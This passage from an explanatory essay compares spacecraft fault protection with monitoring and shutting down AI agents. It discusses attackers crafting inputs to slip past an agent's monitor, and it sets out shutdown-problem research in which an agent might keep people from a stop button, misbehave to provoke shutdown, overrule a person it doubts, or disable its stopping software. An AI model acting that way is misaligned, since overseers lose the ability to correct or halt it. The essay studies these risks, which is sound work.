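People may also delay stopping a system when they know they should. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares this to NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold. An automatic trigger avoids that hesitation, but stopping can also hurt outsiders, as Waymo's stalled taxis did. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* describes a scenario in which AI systems control medication doses and food supplies, so shutting them down could kill people.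 It proposes switching to weaker, safer models instead.

Spacecraft monitors measure physical quantities such as voltage and temperature, but an agent's hazards often depend on meaning. Whether an e-mail reveals a secret depends on what the secret is and who will read the message, and ordering the wrong product looks much like ordering the right one. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple rule that looked for repeated actions. It detected 75% of the harmful duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. Waiting for a warning to repeat also helps less with agents, because a second voltage reading is new evidence, while a model that rereads the same e-mail is likely to repeat its first judgement. Some warning signs are still easy to count, such as money spent or records deleted, and fixed limits like Gunndu's should work well for those.

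The dust around Rosetta's comet interfered with the star trackers by accident, but an attacker can study an AI agent's monitor and keep trying until something gets past it. A monitor that catches 95% of hazards in testing might catch almost none of those an attacker designs to evade it. Attackers could also set off alarms to stop an agent's work or to hide a real attack among false alarms. Spacecraft fault protection offers little guidance on such attacks, and computer security is a better place to look.

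A flaw on one spacecraft usually affects one mission, but millions of copies of a model can share the same fault. OpenAI describes a loan company whose chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. With 1,000 applications a day, they would handle about ten, but if every copy failed at once, they would have all 1,000. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut. Having many copies also helps, because developers can learn from far more than 240 events and send one correction to every copy.

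Experts handle every spacecraft safing, often with a test bed and detailed records, and still take an average of 56 hours in the JPL data. An agent's alarm may go to someone who asked it to change a database because they didn't know how. To decide sensibly, that person needs to know what the agent has changed, what it wants to do next and what will happen if nobody answers. Even experts misread SOHO's alarms, so explaining this plainly won't always be enough.

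### Systems that may have a reason to avoid shutdown

Unlike a spacecraft, an AI system that pursues a goal might have a stake in whether its engineers switch it off, because it can't finish its work while it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

Soares and colleagues study an imaginary agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The agent acts, its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and then it acts again. The researchers want the agent to shut down if the button is pressed, without trying to cause or prevent the press. If the button isn't pressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

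Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down after a button press earns only 5, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise when the reward for shutdown is far enough below or above the value of carrying on. Making the two equal removes both incentives in their simplest example, but leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. They knew of no design that met all their requirements. They add that a safe shutdown is difficult to define, which is also a practical problem when an agent is halted halfway through a task.

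Punishing the agent for deception or for blocking the button didn't seem a good solution to them. The agent would still have an incentive to look for ways to avoid shutdown that the penalties didn't cover.

The main reply, which Thorstad (2026) makes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that when people urgently ask an agent to stop, it should take the request as evidence that continuing might be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to obey. Anyone trying to show that a dangerous agent would be hard to shut down would have to assume that it cares little about people or badly misunderstands them. Thorstad, who mostly addresses later versions of the argument, also points out that some solutions make agents less useful. For example, researchers trained simple agents to be indifferent to how long they ran, and the agents passed up rewards they could have collected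 by running longer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) had already modeled the idea that people's decisions carry information. In the model, a robot has the same goal as a person but is uncertain what that goal is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, deferring to them is worth 6 on average, because they permit the good action and prevent the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

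Even if the person in this example chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4 points, which is more than acting is worth. With equal gains and losses, the robot does better by deferring as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. So a robot that is 95% sure would overrule a person who is wrong 10% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same general problem, in which a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of its goal and doubts the person's judgement.

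The best-known objection is that the robot's confidence may be mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that if programmers make errors in describing what people might value, the robot can lose its incentive to obey. Suppose they accidentally rule out the possibility that an action is harmful. People would most need the off switch in this situation, but the robot would learn nothing useful from an order to stop, because it would already be certain that the action is good.

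Carey's objection also weakens Thorstad's first reply, since an agent can learn from a request only if it thinks it might be wrong. The objection has less force against the second reply, because an agent that values obedience for its own sake would stop even if it thought the order was a mistake. Soares's example and the off-switch game both describe idealised agents, so neither can be used to predict how often a language model will resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, which usually stopped when they could verify that the order was genuine, but none did so every time.

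Builders can give separate, simpler software the power to stop an AI agent, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. Deep Space 1's engineers did much the same with Remote Agent. This works for an AI agent only if the agent can't disable that software or persuade the people in charge of the software not to use it.
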